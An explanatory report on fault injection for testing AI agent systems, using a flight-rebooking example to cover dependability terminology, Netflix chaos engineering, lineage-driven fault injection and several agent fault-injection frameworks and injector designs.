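# Fault injection for testing AI agent systems: planner, memory, tools and environment

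## What is fault injection, and what parts of an AI agent can it test?

Fault injection is a testing method in which engineers deliberately put a chosen fault into a system and watch what the system does. It began with hardware in the 1970s, when engineers shorted connections on circuit boards, and later spread to software. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) describes it as a way to anticipate the worst that faulty software can cause. Waiting for faults to occur on their own is usually impractical because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to reproduce in a live system. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) makes this point about communication between AI agents.

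Most fault-injection work on AI agents dates from 2025 and 2026. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions, such as searching a database or sending a message, and reading each result before it chooses the next. An example is an airline's agent that changes flight reservations. A customer with a seat on Friday's morning flight from Denver to Chicago asks it for the earliest flight that leaves after 17:00.

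### Fault, error and failure

Fault injection takes its vocabulary from dependability engineering, which studies whether people can justifiably trust a system to deliver its service. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the definitions that researchers who test agents still treat as standard. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

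Suppose the agent's search tool reads an outdated timetable and returns 18:40 as the departure time of flight 212, which the airline has since moved to 16:40. The stale time is the fault. The error is that the agent's plan now uses the wrong departure time. If the customer ends up with a seat on a plane that leaves at 16:40, the agent has failed.

A fault does not always lead to an error, or an error to a failure. A fault may lie dormant because nothing uses the faulty part. Something may overwrite an error, or the task may never need the wrong value. If the customer had asked about Saturday, for example, the stale Friday time would have done no harm. Engineers can therefore predict little about failures from a list of known faults, and have to run the system to see which ones occur.

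What counts as the fault also depends on where one draws the system boundary. For an engineer who maintains the search tool, the outdated timetable is the fault and the wrong answer is the tool's failure. Avižienis and colleagues account for this by letting the chain repeat, so that one component's failure is an external fault for any component that relies on it. For testing agents, it is convenient to draw the boundary around the agent, so that a tool's wrong answer counts as a fault. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) do this explicitly in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, where they inject faults at the interface between agent and tool and leave the inside of the tool unchanged.

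### The parts of an agent

*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) describes the loop at the centre of most tool-using agents. A program calls the language model, which picks a tool and its inputs. The program then runs the tool and returns the output to the model as a new observation. The loop ends when the model determines that it has enough information to answer the request. Each part of this loop can fail in a different way.

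| Part | What it does in the flight change | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The language model that breaks the request into steps and chooses the next call | The plan loses the step that checks the fare rules |
| Memory | The conversation so far, and notes that last across sessions | A saved note lists a membership status that has lapsed |
| Tools | Functions that search flights, read reservations and change them | The search returns a wrong departure time |
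| Environment | The airline's database, which the agent reads and changes | Another customer takes the last seat between the search and the change |
| Connecting program | Code that passes text and calls between the other parts | It sends a call to the wrong tool |

People easily confuse tool faults with environment faults. In a tool fault, the database is correct but the tool misreports it, so a second source could expose the mistake. An environment fault occurs when the state changes after the agent has read it correctly. For example, if a seat is sold after the agent's search shows it as available, checking the search result more carefully would not have prevented the problem.

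The planner is an awkward target for fault injection because a language model makes mistakes even when no fault is injected. Testers can tamper with the text around the model or damage the model itself. MAS-FIRE, a 2026 framework by Jia and colleagues for multi-agent systems, takes the first approach by modifying prompts, rewriting responses and rerouting messages, according to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026). *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) takes the second, flipping two bits in one of the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and leaving the tools, the environment and the connecting program intact. The damaged weight stays in place for the whole run, so it is used in every later decision.

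For memory, *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) includes "stale context" among its seven classes of fault, along with more familiar ones such as timeouts and malformed output. The connecting program gets less attention, though *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) covers several of its faults: a misrouted call, a forced loop in which the agent repeats the same call, and an oversized response that leaves the model with more text than it can read at once. A misrouted call only counts as an injected fault if it reaches a tool that behaves differently from the intended one.

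### How one wrong value travels

The flight example borrows its setting from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, or standard test. The benchmark's airline agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy, and uses search, booking and modification tools on a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. This report adds the stale departure time for illustration.

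The agent searches for Friday flights and gets flight 212, supposedly at 18:40, and flight 318, at 19:15. Only flight 318 really meets the request. The planner compares the times and chooses flight 212, which is correct given the information it has.

The planner then calls the tool that changes reservations and gives it the reservation number, the flight number and the date. The departure time is not an input, so the tool cannot check it against the timetable. The change goes through as a valid operation, with no error message.

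The agent then tells the customer that the new flight leaves at 18:40. This time matches the request, so the customer has no reason to object. Asking for confirmation before the change would not have helped much, since the customer would have confirmed the false time.

Finally, the agent saves a note that this customer flies to Chicago on Friday at 18:40. On Thursday the customer comes back and asks for a taxi to the airport. Even if the search tool is working again by then, the agent reads its note instead of searching and orders the taxi for 16:30. The error caused by the original fault has become a fault in the new task.

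Whether the agent could have stopped this depends on what it saw along the way. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may return authoritative information that contradicts the injected error before the damage is done, only afterwards, or never. The agent can notice the conflict and undo the change if the change tool returns the full updated reservation, with 16:40 in it, but not if the tool returns only "success". Both runs can end with the same wrong booking, but the agent overlooked evidence only in the run that returned the full reservation.

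### Explicit or implicit, transient or permanent

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. Agent researchers make the same distinction between explicit and implicit faults. An explicit fault produces an error code or a timeout, while an implicit fault is a well-formed response with wrong content.

How long the fault lasts is a separate matter. A transient fault disappears on a retry and a permanent one does not. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, cross the two distinctions to get four kinds of fault for their benchmark, ToolMaze. There a transient fault affects only the initial call, while a permanent one leaves the tool broken or its output corrupted for the rest of the run. Applied to the flight search, the four kinds look like this:

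| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The search returns code 503, "Service Temporarily Unavailable". The agent should call again. | The search returns code 410, because the airline has withdrawn this version of the tool. The agent should use another tool, or stop and explain. |
| Implicit | One response contains the old departure time. A second call would correct it. | Every response contains the old departure time. Only another source can reveal the mistake. |

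An implicit transient fault is among the easiest to repair, since one more call is enough, but the response gives no sign that the agent should retry.

Implicit faults also vary widely in how hard they are to detect. Some of ToolMaze's implicit faults break the laws of physics, contradict themselves or lack required fields, and an attentive reader could catch those from the response alone. An 18:40 departure is plausible, so an agent can't detect that error from the response alone, and missing it doesn't necessarily mean the agent reasoned badly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* gives an example of intermediate difficulty, in which a tool cuts its result short and the agent sees a normal list with the end missing.

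Some faults don't fit the grid well. A tool that hangs gives no response, so the fault becomes explicit only if the connecting program has a timer that reports the missing response. Iannillo and colleagues also add intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts. A successful retry doesn't show that such a fault has ended, because the next call may fail again.

### The four things an experiment must specify

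Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, proposed injecting physical faults into a prototype in order to check its fault-tolerance mechanisms, the parts meant to keep it working when something breaks. A later paper from the same group, by Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describes any such experiment by four sets, whose initials spell FARM:

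- F, the faults to inject. For the flight agent: the first search returns 18:40 for flight 212.
- A, the activation data, meaning the work that the system does during the test and that brings the fault into play. Here it is the customer's request for a departure after 17:00.
- R, the readouts. These are the records of what happened, such as every tool call, the messages, the final database and the saved notes.
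- M, the measures that the tester computes from the other three, for example the share of runs that end with a seat on flight 318.

Testers most easily neglect A. If the workload never touches the faulty part, the fault stays dormant, and Arlat and colleagues treat such an experiment as not significant when the aim is to learn how well a system copes with errors. This is a problem in testing agents because they choose their own steps. When Iannillo made tools hang in 2025 tests of GPT-4, a smaller GPT-4 variant and o3, some runs still ended with the right answer, but in all of those runs the agent had never called the blocked tool. Anyone who checked only the final answers would have wrongly concluded that those agents had coped with the fault.

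Arlat and colleagues name two uses for the results. Testers can find and repair defects in the fault-handling mechanisms, or estimate how well those mechanisms will work in operation. For the second use, they also recommend statistically sampling both the faults and the workload from those expected in operation. Even then, the experiment gives only the conditional probability of failure once the fault has occurred. Calculating the probability of failure in service also requires knowing how often the fault occurs, which injection experiments don't measure.

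### Why ordinary benchmarks miss this

In τ-bench, each tool is a deterministic Python function that reads and writes one database. When the conversation ends, the scorer compares that database with the correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts. The tools return errors when the agent makes a bad call, for example by trying to use a payment method the customer does not have. However, they never return false data, such as a wrong departure time.

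When the tools are always correct, an agent is better off accepting every value they return. An agent that looks up the reservation after changing it, to check the time, makes an extra call and gets the same score as an agent that never checks. Running each task many times does not separate the two agents, because the wording of the conversation varies but the tools stay correct.

τ-bench is no exception. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, compared six agent benchmarks and found controlled fault injection in none of them, with partial credit for one. Zhu and colleagues call the assumption of stable and truthful tools the "happy path" fallacy. As late as October 2026 Iannillo and colleagues still described current benchmarks as assuming that tools respond correctly and on time. The airline task remains in use too: *AppSci-Bench* (2026), from November, scores 50 cases from its successor,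 τ²-bench, with that benchmark's published rule.

The test doesn't inject this fault, but its scoring rule would work well enough if it did. With the stale time injected, the final database would show flight 212 instead of flight 318, and the agent would fail the task. However, a scorer that checks only the database and the messages would miss the saved note, which is stored in neither.

### Neighbouring methods

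Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs to see what breaks. In the flight example, the customer's request is ordinary, and the fault is in a component the agent relies on.

Mutation testing evaluates a program's existing tests by making small changes to the source code and checking whether the tests fail. The same changes could also be used as injected faults.

Adversarial attacks are the most similar to fault injection, and under the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, an attack is an external, malicious fault. An attacker picks the false value that does the most damage, whereas most of the experiments on agents imitate accidents such as outages, misconfigured servers and stale data. Chaos engineering is fault injection, often carried out on systems while customers are using them.

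## What did software engineers learn by breaking their own systems?

Chaos engineering took shape at Netflix, which runs everything except video delivery on servers rented from Amazon. These servers can shut down without warning, but this happened too rarely to keep programmers prepared. In TechHQ's *How Netflix pioneered Chaos Engineering*, Netflix engineer Ali Basiri says the team's solution was to make servers shut down during business hours, when engineers could respond, and often enough that nobody could ignore it. By 2011 Netflix was running Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers.

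Netflix's engineers came to design every service to survive the loss of a server, as Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) recount in *Chaos Engineering*. The company then tried larger and smaller faults. In a monthly exercise called Chaos Kong, engineers simulate the loss of a whole Amazon region and send its traffic elsewhere. Failure Injection Testing (FIT) makes individual requests between Netflix's internal services fail.

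Netflix does all of this on its live system because it can't build a full copy for testing. Basiri and colleagues argue that even a full copy would miss some problems, because simulated customers behave differently from real ones. *Automating chaos experiments in production*, a later Netflix paper (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019), gives another reason to inject faults. Netflix's services protect themselves with timeouts, retries and fallbacks, which are default answers such as a list of popular films when the personalised list is unavailable. This code runs only when something breaks, so engineers have less reason to trust it than code that runs all day.

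### A chaos experiment, step by step

Basiri and colleagues illustrate the procedure with Netflix's bookmark service, which records where each viewer stopped watching. The engineers first define a steady state, a measurable output that shows the system is working normally. Netflix uses the number of videos that start playing per second. This number follows a regular daily pattern and, unlike processor load, measures what customers get.

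The engineers next predict that the steady state will hold. If the bookmark service fails, viewers should still be able to watch, though their films will start from the beginning. They then make every request to the bookmark service fail for a small, randomly chosen group of customers, and compare this group with a control group that gets no fault. Without the control group, they could mistake a quiet evening or an unrelated outage for an effect of the fault. If fewer videos start in the experimental group than in the control group, the prediction was wrong and the engineers have found a weakness.

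By 2019 Netflix had automated the process. Its platform typically puts 1% of users in each group and sends each group's requests to a separate small cluster of servers. Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 and 5, and the platform stops one early if customers suffer too much. Together, experiments may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. Chaos engineers call the damage an experiment can do its "blast radius", and *Principles of Chaos Engineering* (2019), the field's manifesto, obliges them to contain it.

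One of the automated experiments delayed a call by about 900 milliseconds. The calling program's timeout (the longest it would wait for an answer) was so long that waiting calls took up its entire pool of threads, the workers that handle calls. The program then had to reject new calls and serve fallbacks. The remedy was to shorten the timeout. Testing the timeout or the pool size alone would probably not have revealed the problem, because the timeout was too long only for a pool of that size.

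The platform also missed some problems. FIT could inject only one type of error at each point. In one experiment it made a service return errors, and the rest of Netflix coped well. But FIT could not imitate a real incident in which all of that service's servers vanished from the directory that other services use to find them. The choice of steady state can also hide problems. If Netflix stopped working on every television of one rare brand, total video starts would barely change.

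Some engineers who adopt the method don't experiment on live customers. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a literature review, found that fewer sources discuss experiments in production than discuss steady states and hypotheses, although Netflix's engineers treat all three as core principles.

### Errors that the software had already reported

Evidence from outside Netflix strongly supports the concern about rarely used fault-handling code. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They randomly sampled 198 failures from the projects' bug trackers, using only tickets dated 2010 or later with one of the three highest priority ratings. To exclude bugs found in internal testing, they left out tickets reported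 by the person assigned to fix the bug. Two people analysed each failure separately, and the team reproduced 73 of them.

Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data. In 92% of these, the software detected a survivable problem and raised an explicit error, but the code that handled the error did the wrong thing. Incorrect error handling contributed to only 25% of the other failures.

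Many of the mistakes were crude. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error handler did nothing or only logged the error, shut down the whole cluster over a minor error, or contained a note such as "TODO" in place of code. HBase, for example, splits a region of a table in two when the region grows too large. If the file system failed temporarily after HBase had removed the old region's record but before it had created the new ones, the handler logged "split failed" and carried on, and the data were lost. The developers fixed this with a retry. In another 23% of the catastrophic failures, any test that ran the faulty handler would have exposed the bug.

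Yuan and colleagues also wrote Aspirator, a program that searches source code for the crude patterns. It found 121 new bugs in nine systems, as well as five empty error handlers in its own code.

This is a good argument for testing error handlers, but a weaker one for injecting faults at random. Hadoop's developers already had an error-injection framework, and the sampled failures are probably ones that it missed. Of all 198 failures, 77% needed more than one event to trigger them, usually in a particular order, so a random fault will rarely arrive when the system is vulnerable. Yuan and colleagues recommend working backward from each error handler to a test that reaches it. Given the right sequence of events, 74% of the failures occur every time, and 98% can be reproduced on no more than three machines.

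The 92% doesn't measure how often a mishandled error leads to catastrophe, and bug trackers don't record the many errors that software handles correctly. The figure also mostly describes crashes, hangs and lost data. Of the 44 failures in the sample in which the system produced an incorrect result, only one met the definition of catastrophic.

### Working backwards from a success

A system with *n* possible faults has 2ⁿ combinations of them, so testers need a way to choose which to test. At Netflix, the engineer Kolton Andrus met with the team behind each service, discussed what could go wrong, and ran the tests by hand. InfoQ (2016) reports that Andrus looked for a better way and found a recorded talk by Peter Alvaro, a computer scientist. The talk described a method that Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein published as *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (2015).

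Lineage-driven fault injection uses a result's lineage, the record of which data and computations contributed to it, to choose which faults to inject. It assumes that a system tolerates a fault only if it has another way to reach the right result. Alvaro and Tymon (2017) write in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* that "fault tolerance is redundancy". The tester starts from a successful result, traces what produced it, and looks for a combination of faults that would block every way of reaching it.

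Suppose an airline's website has to look up a departure time. It normally asks server A. If A doesn't answer, the program makes a retry, R, which sends the request to server B. The lookup succeeds with A, or with B and R together, but the tester doesn't know this yet. The search goes as follows:

1. Run the lookup without faults and trace it. The trace shows only A.
2. Find the faults that would remove every known support. So far this is just {A}.
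3. Inject that fault. The lookup still succeeds, and the new trace shows R and B. The model of the system becomes "A, or B and R".
4. Work out the failure sets again. Blocking the first route requires A to fail, and blocking the second requires B or R to fail. Writing *a*, *b* and *r* for the three failures, both routes are blocked when *a* ∧ (*b* ∨ *r*), which is the same as (*a* ∧ *b*) ∨ (*a* ∧ *r*). The minimal failure sets are {A, B} and {A, R}.
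5. Inject each set. If the lookup fails, the tester has found a combination that the system can't survive. If it succeeds, there must be a third route, which the tester adds to the model before repeating the calculation.

If there is no third route, the method takes three experiments instead of the seven needed to try every combination. It skips {B}, {R} and {B, R} because A alone would still carry the lookup, and {A, B, R} because smaller sets already cover it. In a large system, a program called a solver does the calculation in step 4.

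A failure set isn't always a bug. No program can read the timetable when both servers are down, and the airline may accept that risk. The set {A, R} is more worrying because server B is working but the customer still gets no answer.

### The method at Netflix

The original prototype simulated programs written in a special research language, and could run the same request repeatedly. Netflix had no production-scale test system in which to replay a customer's request, and its software changed constantly. In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) therefore grouped requests that used the same set of services, and treated the next customer's request in a group as a repeat of the previous one. Because these requests were only roughly alike, the team tried each set of faults on several of them and recorded a bug only if more than 75% failed.

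Netflix engineers also found it surprisingly hard to tell whether a request had failed. Some services returned the standard code for success, "200 OK", even when the customer saw an error. The team switched to reports from customers' devices, but some injected faults disabled the reporting as well. After that, they counted a missing report as a failure.

Their case study is App Boot, the request that loads the first lists of films when a customer opens the app. It involves dozens of services, and testing every combination of faults would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. One hypothesis was that App Boot would fail without the cache that stores ready-made lists. When the team disabled the cache, another service rebuilt the lists from their parts. After that, the method tested the cache's failure only together with a failure somewhere on this backup route. It covered App Boot in just under 200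 experiments and found 11 new critical failures, several of which required a combination of faults.

Nobody would try all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so that figure makes the saving look larger than it is in practice. Alvaro and colleagues don't report how many of the 11 failures a random search of the same length would have found. Still, a random search is unlikely to find the right combination when a failure needs several specific faults at once. Researchers who test self-driving cars have instead used Bayesian inference to narrow the choice of faults.

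### Retries that make things worse

The retry in the lookup example helps keep the system working, but retries can also cause failures. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* lists "retry storms" among the weaknesses that experiments should look for. *Implementing Chaos Engineering in Financial Payment Systems* (Adedeji, 2026) describes a case from payment systems on Amazon's cloud in which retry logic multiplied the load on a database by 2.4.

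Suppose a program tries each query up to three times, and each attempt fails with probability *p*. The average number of attempts per query is then 1 + *p* + *p*². When 10% of attempts fail, this is 1.11, an increase that would be easy to miss. When 80% fail, it is 2.44. (These settings don't come from Adedeji's systems.) The extra attempts arrive when the database is already struggling, so they can push *p* higher still. A test that injects only one failed query would miss this problem because the retry would succeed.

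Adedeji also describes a failover, or switch to a backup, that took 93 seconds. A setting let programs remember a server's network address for up to 60 seconds before looking it up again. An engineer who used that limit to predict the length of the outage would have underestimated it by 33 seconds.

Adedeji argues that payment systems violate three assumptions of standard chaos engineering: that experiments stop cleanly, that engineers can know the blast radius in advance, and that they are allowed to experiment in production. A duplicate payment remains after the experiment ends, whereas a customer whose bookmark disappears for an hour loses very little. Agents that book flights or change records pose the same problem.

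### Repeatable runs and visible failures

Lineage-driven fault injection assumes that if a system has survived a set of faults once, it will survive them again in the same circumstances. Alvaro and Tymon acknowledge that this is a weakness even for ordinary distributed systems, where timing varies from run to run. It is a bigger problem for agents. On the airline's website, code triggers the retry whenever server A fails to answer. In an agent, the language model may decide whether to retry, and it may retry in one run and give up in the next. The fault set {A} alone can then cause a failure in some runs, even if the system survived it in an earlier experiment.

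Recording the model's output makes runs repeatable again. For *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) captured 96 model responses before the fault trials began and reused them in every configuration of the surrounding program, so that the configurations could be compared fairly. However, no model was running during the trials, so they couldn't show how a model reacts to a fault.

Chaos engineering also depends on being able to detect failures. Netflix can use video starts as a measure because a customer's device can report whether the film is playing. An agent may not get confirmation of what its actions have done. In Xu's example, an agent updates a support ticket and the response gets lost. If the agent retries, it may apply the update twice, but if it continues as if the update had worked, a failed update may go unnoticed.

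A measure like video starts would also miss the stale departure time from the flight example, because no call fails. Alvaro and Tymon considered unit tests adequate for corrupted responses. That is reasonable when a program has a fixed rule for recognising them, but a plausible wrong departure time breaks no such rule.

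## How is a fault put into a running agent?

Most injectors are small pieces of code that sit between two parts of an agent. When one part sends something to the other, such as a search result, the injector alters, delays or drops it. The code on either side stays the same, so testers can use an injector on an agent they didn't write. Where they place the injector determines which faults they can imitate.

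| Where the fault enters | What a tester can alter | What stays untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The inputs, the reply, the delay, or whether the tool runs at all | The agent's loop, prompts and memory |
| Tool server | The list of tools and their descriptions, as well as calls and replies | The agent's program and the code of the tools |
| Model interface | The text that goes into the language model and the text that comes out | The model itself and the tools |
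| Prompt | An agent's role or the user's request | The model, the tools and all later messages |
| Message between agents | The content, the recipient or the number of copies | Each agent's own instructions and tools |
| Memory store | Saved notes and earlier conversation | The live data behind the tools |
| Running process | Whether a program, machine or network link works, and how fast | The wording of every message |

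### The tool call and the tool server

In ChaosLLM, Iannillo wraps the agent code that runs the tool the model has picked. The wrapper imitates an unreachable tool by raising an error before the tool runs, a slow tool by pausing the program, and a hang by never returning. To imitate a wrong answer, it lets the tool run and then alters the result, for example by adding a random amount to a number.

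This wrapper works with LangChain, one library for building agents. Iannillo suggested moving the injector to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for messages between agents and tools, so that faults would enter before any library processed the reply.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool server is a program that offers tools, and the agent's program contains a client that connects to it. *Tools* (2026), part of the official MCP specification, describes the two main exchanges. The client sends a "tools/list" request and receives each tool's name, description and expected inputs. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a "tools/call" request with the name and inputs, and the server returns the result. An injector can act as a proxy that relays messages between the client and the server. It can then alter the tool descriptions before the model reads them, which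 a wrapper around the tool call can't do because it runs only after the model has chosen a tool.

The proxy has to send the right kind of error. MCP has "protocol errors", for example when a request names an unknown tool, and "tool execution errors", for example when a departure date is in the past. Clients should pass execution errors to the model, but they don't have to pass on protocol errors. A tester who injects a protocol error may be testing only the client, because the error may not reach the model.

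A July 2026 change to MCP should make proxies simpler. Previously, a client calling a tool over the web first opened a session and included the session's number in each later request. Now every request is self-contained, according to the preview of the release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). However, a request sent over the web must now name the tool in both its header and its body, and servers reject it if the two differ. A proxy that tries to misroute a call by changing only the body will therefore cause an explicit error.

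A server that has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier to repeat in later calls. If an injector swaps that identifier once, the model may use the wrong one for the rest of the task.

### The model, the prompt and messages between agents

General toolkits for building agents now include fault injectors. In the Strands toolkit, a tester adds a plugin to the agent and lists the faults in a test case, as Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing* describes. The plugin can inject faults into both tool calls and model calls. It can cancel a model call and substitute a refusal or an empty reply. It can also alter the model's answer by cutting off structured data halfway, adding fabricated citations, or inserting a confident claim of success at the start.

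Strands injects model faults only into the model's final answer. It does not alter messages that call tools, on the grounds that damaging them would break the agent's loop rather than test its resilience. These faults therefore mostly test the people and programs that use the agent's output.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) alters tool calls. It uses three mechanisms to inject 15 types of fault into systems of several cooperating agents.

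Prompt modification changes the instructions. Before the agents start, MAS-FIRE can give one of them two conflicting roles, such as developer and tester, or tell it to accept everything another agent says. It can also add incompatible requirements to the user's request or make it vague, for example by changing "Sort by revenue descending" to "Organize the data appropriately".

Telling one agent to trust another does no harm unless the other makes an error. In Table-Critic, one of the systems Jia and colleagues tested, one agent checks another's answers about tables. The researchers told the checker to trust those answers and also put errors into the reasoning it was supposed to check. This is a compound fault, so the result can't be attributed to the prompt alone.

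Response rewriting intercepts an agent's output on its way to a tool or another agent. When the change depends on meaning, a second language model (GPT-5 mini in these experiments) rewrites the text according to a template. It might add a circular dependency to a plan, drop a constraint, replace a fact with a plausible falsehood, or swap the chosen tool for a similar one. In the flight example, it could delete the fare-rules check from the planner's output. Ordinary code handles changes that don't depend on meaning, such as removing a bracket from a tool call so the tool can't parse it.

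Message rerouting changes how a message is delivered but not its text. MAS-FIRE sends a message back to its sender, delivers many copies of it, or sends it to agents that don't need it. Jia and colleagues could do this in only one of their three systems, MetaGPT, because the others have no separate component for passing messages.

### Memory and the running process

MAS-FIRE also uses simple rules to delete early messages from the conversation history or to compress the history so heavily that details disappear. Both faults affect the agent's memory of the current task.

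A tester can inject a fault into notes that last across sessions by editing the store before the task or by altering a note each time the agent reads it. Suppose a customer's gold membership has lapsed, but the injected note lists it as valid. If the tester edited the store, an agent that discovers the mistake can correct the note and end the fault. If the injector alters every read, the correction has no visible effect, and the agent may seem to have forgotten it. Editing the store better imitates an outdated note, while altering every read better imitates a broken retrieval program.

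Faults in the running process are coarser than altered messages. Tools like Chaos Monkey shut down machines, containers (isolated packages of software) or network links, but they can't make a search return the wrong time, such as 18:40 instead of 16:40. However, killing a process destroys unfinished work, unlike altering a message, and testers can time the kill to fall between a booking and its confirmation.

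### A random fault on any call

ReliabilityBench uses a wrapper that needs no knowledge of the task. For every tool call, Gupta's algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a random number, and use it to decide whether to inject a fault and which one.
2. If there is no fault, run the tool and return its reply.
3. If the fault is one that a retry could fix, such as a timeout, return an error message without running the tool.
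4. Otherwise, run the tool and return an altered version of its reply.

The main fault experiments used λ = 0.2, which in practice gives each call a 17.5% chance of a fault. Of these faults, 25% are timeouts and 25% are rate limits, where the service refuses a call because it has received too many. Another 20% are partial replies, 15% have changed field names and 15% contain stale data.

The probability that a run of *n* calls has no faults is 0.825ⁿ. In ReliabilityBench, scheduling tasks took about two calls on average and travel tasks about five. At those lengths, 68% of scheduling runs and 38% of travel runs would have no faults. The chance that a particular call returns stale data is 0.175 × 0.15, or about 2.6%, so a tester would need 38 runs on average to see a stale reply to the agent's first flight search.

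Random injection is useful for testing how an agent copes with generally unreliable tools, including several faults in one run. It is less suited to comparing agents, because an agent that makes more calls will meet more faults, and one agent may lose a vital search while another loses a call it didn't need. Using the same random numbers for each agent doesn't solve this, because the agents soon make different calls.

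A more serious problem is that a timeout in ReliabilityBench always means the tool never ran, so a retry is always safe. Such a timeout can't reproduce Xu's support-ticket example, where the update may have gone through even though the response was lost. Strands also cancels the call when it injects a timeout. Lewandowska's *Beyond Success Rate* injects every kind of fault by returning an invented reply instead of running the tool. To test whether an agent checks if a call took effect before retrying it, the injector has to run the tool and then discard the reply.

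### A fault that follows the agent's choice

Zhu and colleagues argue that random faults make it hard to compare how efficiently agents find another route. In their benchmark, ToolMaze, each task has a fixed rule that specifies where the fault occurs and what the agent receives, so every model that encounters the fault gets the same false reply.

A fixed rule works poorly when a task can be done in several ways. Suppose an agent can look up flights with either the airline's search tool or a travel agency's. If the rule is to break the airline's tool, an agent that starts with the agency's will never encounter the fault. If the rule is to break both, no agent can recover.

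ToolMaze solves this by putting interchangeable tools into an "alternative group" and attaching the fault to the group:

1. The agent calls any tool in the group.
2. ToolMaze assigns the fault to that tool and returns the prepared reply.
3. It switches off further faults in the group, so the alternatives work normally.
4. A transient fault ends with that call, while a permanent one stays with the chosen tool.

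An alternative can be a single tool or a chain of tools. A group can contain one tool that does a whole job and a chain that does the same job in steps, or it can contain two different chains. The most complex tasks have several branches, each with its own group, and ToolMaze applies the rule to each branch separately, so a run can contain one fault per branch.

Any agent that reaches the group will encounter the fault, whichever route it takes. An agent can still go wrong before then, so ToolMaze also records whether the agent encountered the fault in each run.

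This design makes switching tools more reliable than it often is in practice. Two flight searches may read the same outdated timetable, and the second would then return the same wrong result as the first. To simulate this, a tester would have to give the same false value to every tool that uses the timetable.

### Record, replay and change one reply

Developers often want to know why their own agent failed and whether a fix works. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, built an injector for this purpose that sits between an agent and an MCP server. It works as follows:

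1. Run the agent on the task with its real tools. Store each reply in a cache, labelled with the tool's name, the inputs and the number of the call. This is the clean run.
2. Choose one call, such as the first flight search, and one of 12 types of fault.
3. Run the agent again from the start. When it makes a call that matches one in the cache, return the stored reply. At the chosen call, return an altered version.
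4. Once the agent takes a different path from the clean run, send its later calls to the real tools.
5. If the developer has a fix, such as an automatic retry, run the agent a third time with the fix and the same fault. Check whether the failure has gone.

Without the cache, a flight might sell out between the clean run and the faulted run, and the developer could mistake the effect of the sellout for that of the injected fault. Replaying the stored replies prevents this until the agent acts differently than it did in the clean run.

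AgentCheck replays the tools' replies but runs the model afresh, so the model might choose a different first step even before it encounters the fault. Xu's experiment, described in the previous section, did the reverse, replaying the model's responses and varying the program around it. Mazumder and Lia set the models' randomness to its minimum, re-ran 36 of their 120 scenarios and got the same verdicts, which is reassuring, but two runs can reach the same verdict by different paths. Developers can check their own agent by repeating the replay without the fault and seeing whether it still diverges from the original run.

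AgentCheck changes only one reply per run. That makes the cause of a failure easier to find, but it can't show what happens when two tools fail together.

### Injecting one stale departure time

The injector for the flight example can be short. It has to find flight 212 in the search result and replace the current times with those from the old timetable:

```
old_times = {departs: "18:40", arrives: "22:10"}   # now 16:40 and 20:10
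done = false

on_tool_call(name, inputs):
    reply = run_tool(name, inputs)                 # the real search runs
    if name == "search_flights" and not done:
        for flight in reply.data:
            if flight.number == 212 and flight.date == FRIDAY:
                log("original", reply)
                replace_times(flight, old_times)
                reply.text = write_as_text(reply.data)
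                log("altered", reply)
                done = true
    return reply
```

The variable "done" makes the fault transient, since a second search will return 16:40. Without it, every search would return the old time. The code doesn't change replies from other tools, so an agent that looks up the reservation afterwards could still find the correct time. To imitate an outdated timetable that all the airline's tools share, the injector must alter those replies too.

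The ready-made faults in Strands shorten text, remove fields or fill them with garbage, but none returns a plausible but outdated value.

### What can go wrong with an injector

The injector above may never find anything to alter. Suppose the agent asks the search tool only for flights after 17:00. The real search will leave out flight 212, which departs at 16:40, so the loop will finish without changing anything. The agent will book flight 318 and appear to have survived the fault, even though none was injected. A tester could detect this from the log, which would contain no altered reply.

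Other parts of the system can also keep a fault from reaching the model. MCP clients may cache the tool list for a period the server sets, which is five minutes in the specification's example. If a proxy changes a tool's description during that time, the model may keep reading the old one. Automatic retries can hide a fault too. In AgentCheck, the retry wrapper catches a timeout and calls the tool again before the agent receives anything. The system has recovered, but the test doesn't show how the model would respond to a timeout.

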